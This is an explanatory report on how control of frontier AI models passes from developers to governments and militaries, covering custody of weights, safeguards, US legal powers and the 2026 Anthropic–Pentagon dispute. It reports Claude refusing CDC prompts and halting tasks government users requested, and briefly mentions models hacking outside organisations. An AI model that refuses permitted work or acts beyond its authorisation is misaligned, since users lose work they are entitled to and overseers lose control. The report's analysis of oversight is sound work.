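# Handing a powerful AI system from its developers to a government or military authority

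## What changes hands when an AI system is transferred

An AI system is transferred when a government or military authority takes over some or all of the developer's control of it. This can happen through a contract, a licence, a legal order or an outright purchase. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can then write, analyse documents, produce computer code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Defence and intelligence agencies want them for work ranging from reading foreign intelligence to studying how plutonium ages.

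The developer, or builder, of an AI system is the organisation and staff that designed and trained it. The receiving authority is the government body or military command that takes it over. Disputes in the United States made the division of control between the two a practical question in 2026. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) excluded Anthropic from its systems after a quarrel over terms of use, and a June order dealt with access to a frontier model. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets two presidential directives of that June as a turn towards a more "custodial" stance.

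### The parts of a working system

The model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Weights are easy to copy, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that, unlike nuclear capability, they can spread around the world within hours. A developer that delivers weights therefore normally keeps its own copy and has no sure way to get the delivered copy back.

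To be of use, weights need chips, servers, software that feeds in prompts (the user's questions and instructions) and returns the answers, and usually an application for the particular job. The hardware can be extensive. Venado, a supercomputer in New Mexico that runs an OpenAI model, has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper processors, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), one of the two June directives, uses the term "AI technology stack" to cover chips, cloud services, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. That definition leaves out tests and people, which the memorandum covers under other headings.

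Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from doing certain things. Whether a safeguard is transferred with the model depends on where it is located. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts about Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and the results of that training are in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. The commercial version also runs alongside software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a limited monitor. It records risk scores for prompts but cannot interrupt anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

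Safeguards that suit one customer can obstruct another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix this. Whether a trained-in restriction is a protection or a defect has since become a legal question. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Anthropic was "manipulating" Claude's design, under one supply-chain law, when it trained such restrictions into the model (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

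A usage policy is a developer's written rules on what customers may do with a model. The customer agrees to the rules, but the model itself need not be built to follow them. The policy that covered Claude's defence users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

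Test suites and records are less visible and easier to forget in a contract. A test suite is a set of prompts and tasks that engineers rerun whenever something changes, to compare the new results with the old. Claude's evaluators work in roughly this way, giving the model prompts that mimic real use and comparing its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Without the baselines, an evaluator cannot tell whether an answer is odd for that model. Training records show what the model learned from and which faults the builder tried to correct, and incident records show which faults came back. The White House defines "AI incident response" to include preparation, detection, analysis, repair and recovery. A receiving authority would struggle to do the analysis without the builder's files.

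A transfer also involves the people who know the system's faults. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for their importance in an email to the Pentagon in January 2026. He wrote that the limits his company proposed came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their edge cases and failure modes. He was an interested party in a negotiation, and the Pentagon could fairly answer that it knows its own operations better. But even replacing a model can require help from its developers. When the Pentagon moved to replace Claude, Anthropic offered continuing support from its engineers for as long as the transition required and the government permitted.

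### Five kinds of control

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI as having no single centre of control, because no organisation holds the whole chain of model, computers, application and deployment. Control over a single system similarly divides into at least five powers that can be transferred separately.

Ownership is legal title to the weights and code, including the right to sell or license them. Custody is physical or technical possession, which depends on whose machines hold the weights and who can access them. The right to decide on use covers which tasks the system does and for whom. Change authority is the right and the technical ability to modify, update or disable the system. The right to judge safety is the recognised power to determine whether the system is safe enough for a stated use, and to have that finding count.

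A third party can have custody of the system instead of the developer or the government. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the OpenAI model runs, is part of the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons complex, but a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the lab.

Change authority covers several abilities. The White House separates "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, from "steerability", the ability to shape its internal behaviour. An authority with a copy on its own machines can monitor the system and switch it off. To reshape the model's internal behaviour, it would generally have to train the model further, which requires the weights in usable form, substantial computing power and skilled staff. Who holds these abilities also depends on the contract.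 Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the safeguards on its models, whereas Google has promised to alter its own when officials ask. Axios credits The Information for the Google terms. Both companies supply models for classified work, and both claim the same red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Tom's Hardware, the Google contract also denies the company any right to veto lawful operational decisions.

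People easily confuse the right to decide how an AI system is used with the right to judge whether it is safe. In February 2026 Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he also said that some uses are beyond what the technology can safely and reliably do. He conceded the first right and claimed the second. But a developer that refuses to supply a model for a use it considers unsafe also restricts that use, and Pentagon leaders called that a veto.

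### Four arrangements

A developer that runs its AI system as a service keeps control of the machines that hold the weights, often in a cloud company's data centre. The customer sends prompts over a network and gets answers back. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the company's Pentagon contract as this kind of service. It says that the deployment is cloud-only, that OpenAI runs and updates the filters, and that its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI does not supply models for "edge devices", computers in the field where a model might steer a weapon. The company argues that it can therefore check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. This account comes from one party to the contract, which has published extracts from it.

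A builder can instead deliver a copy that runs inside a government network. Such a network may be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside systems and nobody can reach it remotely. A classified network is not necessarily air-gapped. OpenAI's Pentagon service is also for classified environments, and OpenAI says it can update its filters there. Working with Microsoft, OpenAI agreed to deliver a copy of o1 or a related model to Venado, a Los Alamos computer, for three national laboratories to use. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network during 2025, and by August it was running o3.

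Claude Gov fits this arrangement too. Anthropic limits access to people who work in classified environments and, according to the district court, only provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces it.

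In private operation under government orders, the company keeps the system and the state directs how the company uses it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly treats frontier models as strategic assets that companies provide and their home governments can control, through export controls among other means. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened a more direct form of control when he warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions. The government took another course, so how a company would run a frontier model day to day under such compulsion is still unknown.

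Full government ownership of American frontier models remains hypothetical. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to set up a national project, including nationalising developers and starting a separate state programme. Formal nationalisation may not be necessary. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government could effectively end private development by monopolising the computing resources that frontier training requires, even if the companies still existed. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts a milder outcome, in which governments seek control over strategic applications and leave the underlying science in other hands.

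In a hypothetical example, a defence ministry wants to use a company's language model to summarise intelligence reports. The table shows who would ordinarily hold each kind of control, though a particular contract or statute could change any entry.

| Kind of control | Service run by the developer | Copy in a government network | Private operation under government orders | Full government ownership |
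|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Company | Company, which licenses the copy | Company | Government |
| Custody | Company or its cloud provider | Ministry or its contractor | Company | Government |
| Right to decide on use | Ministry, within limits the company can enforce | Ministry, within limits that exist only on paper | Government | Government |
| Change authority | Company | Ministry can switch the copy off or refuse a new one; company trains replacements | Company staff do the work; government orders or approves it | Government |
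| Right to judge safety | Company, with some testing by the ministry | Company before delivery, ministry afterwards | Government in law; company staff hold most of the knowledge | Government |

When a copy of the model runs in the ministry's network, the company still owns the model and can sell it to others, but it can't see what that copy does. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Gov. It could not see the prompts, and its part in the Pentagon's evaluations was to respond to feedback and requests. Ownership would give such a company a claim for breach of contract, but only if it learned of the breach. Under government orders, by contrast, the company's staff can see everything but make few of the decisions.

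The table also suggests why a handover is seldom a single event. The ministry might start with the service, take a copy a year later, and then obtain an order forcing the company to remove a restriction from the next version. Each step transfers some kinds of control and leaves the rest in place. Static models add steps because each replacement is a new delivery. Cloud providers and the Pentagon repeat security tests and evaluations for each new Claude model before anyone may use it operationally.

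### Why the ability to judge safety lags behind

Most of the items in that table can change hands within a day, with a signature. On 27 February 2026, the president told agencies to stop using Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, and the government's personnel office both cut it off that day. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove the model from its own systems, so even removing a model can take far longer than deciding to remove it.

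Learning to judge a model takes even longer, because it requires things that an order cannot produce, such as tests with a history of results, records of old faults, and staff who have watched the model fail. Language models are hard to judge because they can give responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and this risk grows when they act with little supervision. The government's own lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose internal workings people cannot readily interpret. Having the weights of such a model does very little to establish whether it is safe, so people have to judge it mainly by its observed behaviour.

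A government receiving an AI system already has some of the knowledge it needs. The Pentagon tests Claude models without Anthropic's supervision, and it knows its own missions and networks better than any outside company can, but it knows the models mainly through those tests. The developer knows the model, but after delivering it into a closed network, cannot see which tasks it is doing. The developer's knowledge then becomes outdated, because a model that was safe enough for one task may not be safe enough for another.

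The White House memorandum shows how legal rights over an AI system can be transferred faster than experience with it. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Lawyers can draft such a clause quickly. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, and gave other officials the same period to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. Standard methods and a reserve of experts would be useful, but experience of how a particular model fails takes longer to build, and most of the people who have it work for the model's developer.

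## Legal powers a government can use to take control

A contract transfers only what the developer agrees to give. If a developer refuses, or officials want something before a contract exists, the government needs another source of power. In the United States, a president who gives orders to a private company must rely on an act of Congress or on the Constitution. The government's power to take things from an AI developer could therefore depend largely on statutes that Congress wrote with factories, mines and patents in mind. Officials need no such legal basis to make a request, and in 2026 they obtained a lot from AI companies by asking.

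### Review before release

The mildest route gives the government early access to a model. President Trump created this route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026), but the White House called off the signing because Trump feared it would hold American companies back.

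Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", the outside organisations that get a new model early. The government can therefore see a model before any of those partners do, and possibly long before the public. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead.

Under the order, the developer keeps ownership and custody of the system and the authority to change it throughout. The order does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or an account on the developer's service, which the developer could later close. It provides no payment for a delayed launch. A closing clause rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer cannot appeal the agency's decision under the order, though it can decline to take part. Another clause rules out mandatory licensing.

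The review passes on only a narrow range of safety knowledge. Officials can judge from a model's skill at breaking into computers how dangerous it would be in the wrong hands, but they learn much less about how the model goes wrong when an intelligence analyst relies on it.

The order also lets developers "collaborate" with the government in choosing the trusted partners, which became the most disputed part of the arrangement. Officials influenced one launch before they had finished designing the review. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, told the government who they were, and said publicly that officials had asked for the limited release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

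In mid-July the broadcaster CNBC reported a more formal arrangement, a programme named Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) summarised the report as saying that a central government body would decide which partners could have new models, and that companies would need its approval before including anyone in a launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) traced CNBC's account to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied it, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The evidence that Gold Eagle has a general power of approval is therefore weaker than the evidence for the limits on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI itself announced.

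The companies had a reason to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that the threat of such action turned a voluntary scheme into licensing without a statute. The think tank is a firm opponent of the administration, and one company's compliance does not prove coercion. Still, it is hard to refuse a request from a government that has just forced a competitor's product off the market. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the lack of rules. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

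Informal pressure is also difficult to challenge because a developer that postpones a launch "voluntarily" has no order to contest in court. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views the government dislikes. A developer might try to rely on that ruling, but it would have to show that the request was backed by a threat, and it would be suing one of its own customers.

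Officials finished the testing framework by the beginning of August and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), but the thresholds and the list of trusted partners stayed secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither side has to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

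A Semafor columnist thought the secrecy concealed very little. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify a language model as safe, that private companies hold most of the knowledge about AI safety, and that the real use of the scheme is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities. That is a fair defence of keeping the test questions classified, because a developer could train a model to pass published ones, but it does not justify hiding the thresholds or the rules for choosing partners. If the columnist is right about where the knowledge is, 30 days of access will leave officials dependent on the developer's own account of what their results mean.

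### Shares and vetoes

A government can also buy shares in a developer, or accept them in return for support. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). The closest precedent is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government converted grants it had promised Intel into a stake of roughly 10 per cent, without a board seat. Such a stake gives the government part ownership but little else, since a 5 per cent shareholder cannot read a model's incident records or stop a release.

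The rights attached to a government's shareholding matter more than its size. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto new models or the sale of weights without buying any stock.

The company has to agree to any of this, so there is normally no appeal to a court, and the two sides negotiate the compensation. Existing shareholders who dislike the terms would have to sue the company. Kalash supports small public stakes but recognises a conflict of interest, because the same government would be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority. He wants a separate public fund to hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended. That would protect regulators from the temptation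 to go easy on a company the state partly owns, but it would also prevent the state from using its shares to influence safety. Kalash's more useful idea for a handover is to make public support conditional on escrow, where a third party keeps safety documents and essential parts of the model in case the company fails. The documents would then still be available after a failure, though the engineers who could explain them might have left.

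Britain has a stronger power over who else acquires a system. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can examine the purchase of a company or asset, attach conditions to it, block it, or unwind it afterwards. Buyers of companies in certain sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government first. The Act's definition of an asset includes software, algorithms and trade secrets, which probably covers model weights, and a deal can fall under the Act even if it only gives someone the right to use an asset. In 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A party to a blocked deal can ask a court to review the decision, but has no general right to compensation. Because the power depends on a transaction, ministers could not use the Act to take a model from a British developer that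 kept it and refused to supply the Ministry of Defence.

### The Defense Production Act

The US government can use the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, to compel unwilling companies to supply it. Three parts of the act survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers. The president can use Title I when he "deems [it] necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The report also describes a required finding that the material is scarce and critical and that the military could not otherwise get it without real hardship in the civilian market.

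A Title I order is still a sale, at a price comparable to what other customers pay. A company can ask the Commerce Department for relief and appeal within the department. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

The government ordinarily uses the Act to have its orders for existing products filled ahead of other customers' orders. Using it to make Anthropic supply an unrestricted Claude, as Hegseth threatened, would have stretched the Act. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that it did not make an unrestricted Claude and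 that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The government could have answered that the product was the same Claude and that a restriction on military use is not a regular term of sale. No court has decided the question. Anthropic's argument that it does not make the product looks stronger if the restriction is in the model's weights, because removing it would mean training a different model, and weaker if the restriction exists only in written terms.

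For a government worried about safety, the Act's main advantage over seizure is that the company's own engineers would still be changing the model. But they would be doing so under protest, and the Act gives the government no power to make them stay. Title VII provides for bringing industry people into government, but it relies on a pool of volunteers.

The government can also use the Defense Production Act to obtain information. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used a power under Title VII of the Act to require developers of the largest models to report how they trained them, how they protected the weights, and what happened in tests where people tried to make the models misbehave. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports are more useful to an authority taking over a system than a priority contract is, and they burden the developer far less, but the 2026 dispute was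 about the power to compel supply.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap spending law that runs to 11 December, as Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Act among several that ended on 11 December, so the Act probably expires then too. The administration certainly regards the Act as still in force, since Trump used it on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.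 By early December the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

A bill in the House of Representatives would renew the Act to 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency or natural disaster, or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The new limit would restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

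### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep an invention secret without taking it from the inventor. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies may inspect the application. If the head of one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time.

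The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation for the harm the secrecy caused and for any government use of the invention. The inventor claims first from the agency and then in court. A separate statute lets the government use a patented invention without the owner's permission, and the owner can sue for reasonable payment but cannot stop the use.

Neither power covers much of an AI company's technology. Developers keep weights and training methods as trade secrets and seldom describe them fully in a patent application, so the Commissioner would usually have nothing to restrict. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody creates it, but American law treats no other information this way. Where a secrecy order did apply, it could harm safety, because an inventor who had found a better way to detect deception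 in models could not share it with other developers without a permit.

### Taking the property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, normally the market price at the time. Model weights and safety records probably qualify as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about test data a chemical company had submitted to regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for. The Court also held that an owner who can sue for payment cannot get an injunction to stop a lawful taking. A developer could therefore lose control of its model immediately, even if it won substantial compensation years later.

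The price would be hard to set. If the government took a copy of a model, the company could go on selling access to its own copy, and a court would have to value the loss of exclusivity. The company might claim that the government's copy made theft more likely and so reduced the value of everything else the company owned. The whole company would be easier to value, at least if its shares traded publicly, but far more expensive to buy.

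Officials would also need a statute. Title II of the Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed it to lapse on 30 June 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A section of the Military Selective Service Act, the law behind the draft, is still in the US Code. It allows the president to order military supplies from a manufacturer and to take possession of the plant, with fair compensation, if the manufacturer refuses. But it applies to "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A general commercial model hardly fits that description, though a special military version might if a court accepted that software is an article and a data centre is a plant.

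President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 without relying on a statute. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and on 8 April he ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over the mills. Day-to-day work hardly changed, because Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that neither any act of Congress nor the president's powers as commander in chief authorised it. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes, but decided against it. Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers struck for about seven weeks.

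Lawyers now use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion more than Black's. Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. A president who seized an AI developer today would have to explain why Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953 and never restored it. Government lawyers could reply that Congress was considering materials such as steel and copper in 1953, not model weights. If a court accepted that argument, the president's power would at best be doubtful rather than at its weakest.

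In *Youngstown*, the steel companies got their mills back eight weeks after the government seized them, which is very fast for a case that went to the Supreme Court. Eight weeks would be too long for an AI developer, because officials could copy the weights on the first day, and a judge who later ordered them to delete the copies would have no sure way to check that they had. *Youngstown* would protect a developer well only if a court stopped the seizure before it began.

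Seizures have gone better for governments when a clear statute authorised them. In August 1916 Congress authorised the president to take over transport systems in time of war. The railways became badly congested after the United States entered the First World War, and President Wilson took control of them on 28 December 1917. In March 1918 Congress passed a law that guaranteed each railway a yearly payment, based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and limited how long federal control could last after the peace. The owners therefore knew early on what they would be paid and that they would get their property back.

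William McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, ran the railways as Director General. He dismissed the railway presidents from their operating roles in 1918 and appointed federal managers, many of them experienced officers of the same railways. His administration pooled equipment, ordered locomotives and freight cars to standard designs, and raised wages. It also lost the government more than $1 billion. McAdoo asked for five more years, and the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress rejected both and returned the lines to their owners on 1 March 1920, after 26 months of federal control. Owners and officials then spent years arguing about the condition of the track and equipment.

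The railway case is the best precedent for a takeover that keeps its experts, but it depended on conditions that an AI takeover might not share. Railwaymen had few other employers because the government was running nearly every major line, while AI researchers could leave for other companies or countries. A railway returned after 26 months is worn but still useful, whereas a frontier model of that age would be obsolete, and its developer would have spent the time without its best staff or its computers. If the government kept a copy of the system, it would still have it after returning the company.

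### The argument over a government-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a takeover in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He thought private companies could not protect such a system from Chinese spies and should not command it. He expected the companies to join the project more or less voluntarily, much as large contractors work with the Pentagon, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

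His argument about spies is strong, but it supports strict security rules more directly than it supports a government project, since the state could impose those rules on private data centres. His deadline has not passed. The events of 2026 match his prediction that Washington would start taking the technology seriously, but officials obtained early access and influence over launches while the researchers stayed in their jobs. His forecast about safety staff is optimistic because it assumes that the key people would all agree to join and be allowed in, and many of them are foreign nationals.

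In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis considered full nationalisation unlikely and predicted that the US government would add one form of control after another while the companies remained private. That prediction has held up well so far. Kalash goes further and argues that nationalisation has already begun, because it starts with equity stakes, procurement, export controls and public computing power. This definition is too loose to be much help, since it would also cover every large defence contractor. The gradual route is best for existing developers, who keep their companies, and for safety staff, who keep their jobs. The danger is that responsibility becomes unclear. If officials choose a model's first customers and company engineers set its safeguards, each group can blame the other when one of those customers misuses the model.

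Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered whether a takeover would be desirable in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compares a single centralised project with several competing ones. Merging them would end the race among Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China. A single project could have better security, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought was uncertain about the overall effect on both racing and security. It was more confident that one project would concentrate power, because no rival would have comparable systems to check it, so it tentatively opposed centralisation.

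A defender of a single project can reply that competition is a poor check if every competitor is cutting corners. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* assumes such a project and considers how to build protections into it. But the concern about power applies especially to safety staff. A researcher at one of several companies who thinks a release is reckless can resign and work for a competitor, and managers know it. In a single classified project, the same researcher would have to leave the field to resign, and could not explain why in public.

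Some people want public control for its own sake. Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, argued for it in *There's Only One Way to Control AI: Nationalization* (2023) because he thought companies competing for profit could not be trusted with the most powerful systems. Disclosures in 2026 that companies' own models had hacked outside organisations make his argument harder to dismiss. But a model would behave the same way under a new owner. The new public body would need largely the same engineers to find the same faults, and it would no longer have an outside regulator that could punish it for hiding them.

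In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that sweeping state control of advanced AI would be unworkable, slow useful innovation and create dangers of its own. He preferred to rely on existing laws, courts and professional standards. Existing developers would then continue their work with their safety teams intact, but those teams would have only as much authority as their employers gave them. Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and if the harm involves a classified network, the case may never reach them.

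## Who can change, restrict or switch off a system after delivery

A developer can change or stop a model after delivery only if it has technical access to the computers that run it, regardless of how the government obtained the model. The contract determines whether the developer may use that access. A developer with access could still alter the model without permission, at the risk of a lawsuit or worse, and US officials spent much of 2026 trying to rule this out.

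### Moving a model into a classified network

Claude is the best-documented case because Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of Anthropic's public sector business, described the process under oath. The blog post *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* summarises his declaration. The post is openly pro-Anthropic, but the district court in California later treated the main technical facts as undisputed.

Anthropic employees with security clearances first fine-tuned (further trained) a version of Claude called Claude Sonnet for classified work. The company later built Claude Gov at its own expense. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Claude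 Gov could analyse top secret documents, and its usage policy dropped some civilian restrictions.

Anthropic delivers the model to a cloud company, which runs it on its own computers for government customers, and Anthropic has no access to it after that. If a network is air-gapped, somebody has to carry the files in on approved storage devices or send them through equipment that passes data in only one direction. Technicians can check that the files arrived intact by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and comparing it with the developer's hash. A match proves that the copy is exact, but not how the model will behave.

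Updates follow the same path. The cloud company and the Pentagon's security reviewers inspect each new version, and the customer retires the old one only after confirming that the replacement performs as expected. Ramasamy compared a delivered model to a cake served in a restaurant, which the chef can't alter and must bake again if it lacks even a teaspoon of baking soda. The comparison describes Anthropic's position well but understates what the government can do. A government with the weights in usable form could train the model further itself, and whoever runs the surrounding software can change that software without retraining the model.

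The developer learns very little about what happens after delivery. Because Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's prompts or risk scores, it depends on customers to report problems, and they may not be free to send the evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance on AI coding tools that took effect on 8 September 2026. Suppliers must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models, and must let designated officials audit the tools. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but engineers usually most want to see the prompt that exposed a fault.

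The table shows what happens to each kind of safeguard when a model moves into a government network.

| Safeguard | Where it is | Who can change it after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour, such as refusing to help make chemical weapons | In the weights, so every copy has it | Whoever trains a new version, normally the developer |
| Standing instructions that the software adds to every prompt | In the software around the model | Whoever runs that software |
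| Filters that check prompts and answers | In separate programs, which someone has to install | Whoever runs them, though the developer may have to supply new versions |
| Monitoring records | On the operator's machines | The operator, who also decides whether the developer sees them |
| Usage policy | In the contract | Both parties, by agreement |

A government that wants fewer restrictions can remove a filter in an afternoon, but may need the developer's help to remove a trained refusal. If a government receives the model without its filters, it may wrongly believe it has the whole safety system, when it has only the part trained into the weights.

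### What each side told the courts

In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered the two sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic replied that it could not see a deployed model, had no technical means of controlling it and had no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon could test each model before using it. Ramasamy had already sworn that there was no back door and that Anthropic could not install an update on its own.

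In March the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could, in theory, update Claude in a way that endangered national security (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). At a hearing in May, Sharon Swingle of the Justice Department told the appeals court that Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto" and that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

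Anthropic has strong evidence that it cannot interfere with an installed copy, and the government has not shown a technical way it could. But this evidence does not address Swingle's concern about hidden restrictions, which the company would have put in before delivery. Reviewers cannot find a trained restriction by reading the weights. They have to trigger it in testing, and they can test only a limited number of situations. A model that refused one rare kind of request might pass every test and then refuse during an operation.

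The government also claimed that models may drift over time, which Anthropic denied. Even with fixed weights, a model's results can get worse if users start giving it different documents or if somebody alters the software around it. The customer therefore has good reason to keep testing, but such a decline is not evidence that the developer interfered.

Rita Lin, the district judge in California, asked whether most technology suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. They could, and many could do so more easily than Anthropic because they can patch their software directly. The risk Swingle described is therefore real but not unique to one company. The appeals court, which ruled for the Pentagon in September, relied on more specific evidence. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once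 stopped tasks that government users requested, without anyone at Anthropic having to intervene. A developer without remote access can still influence how a model behaves in use, but only through choices it made before delivery.

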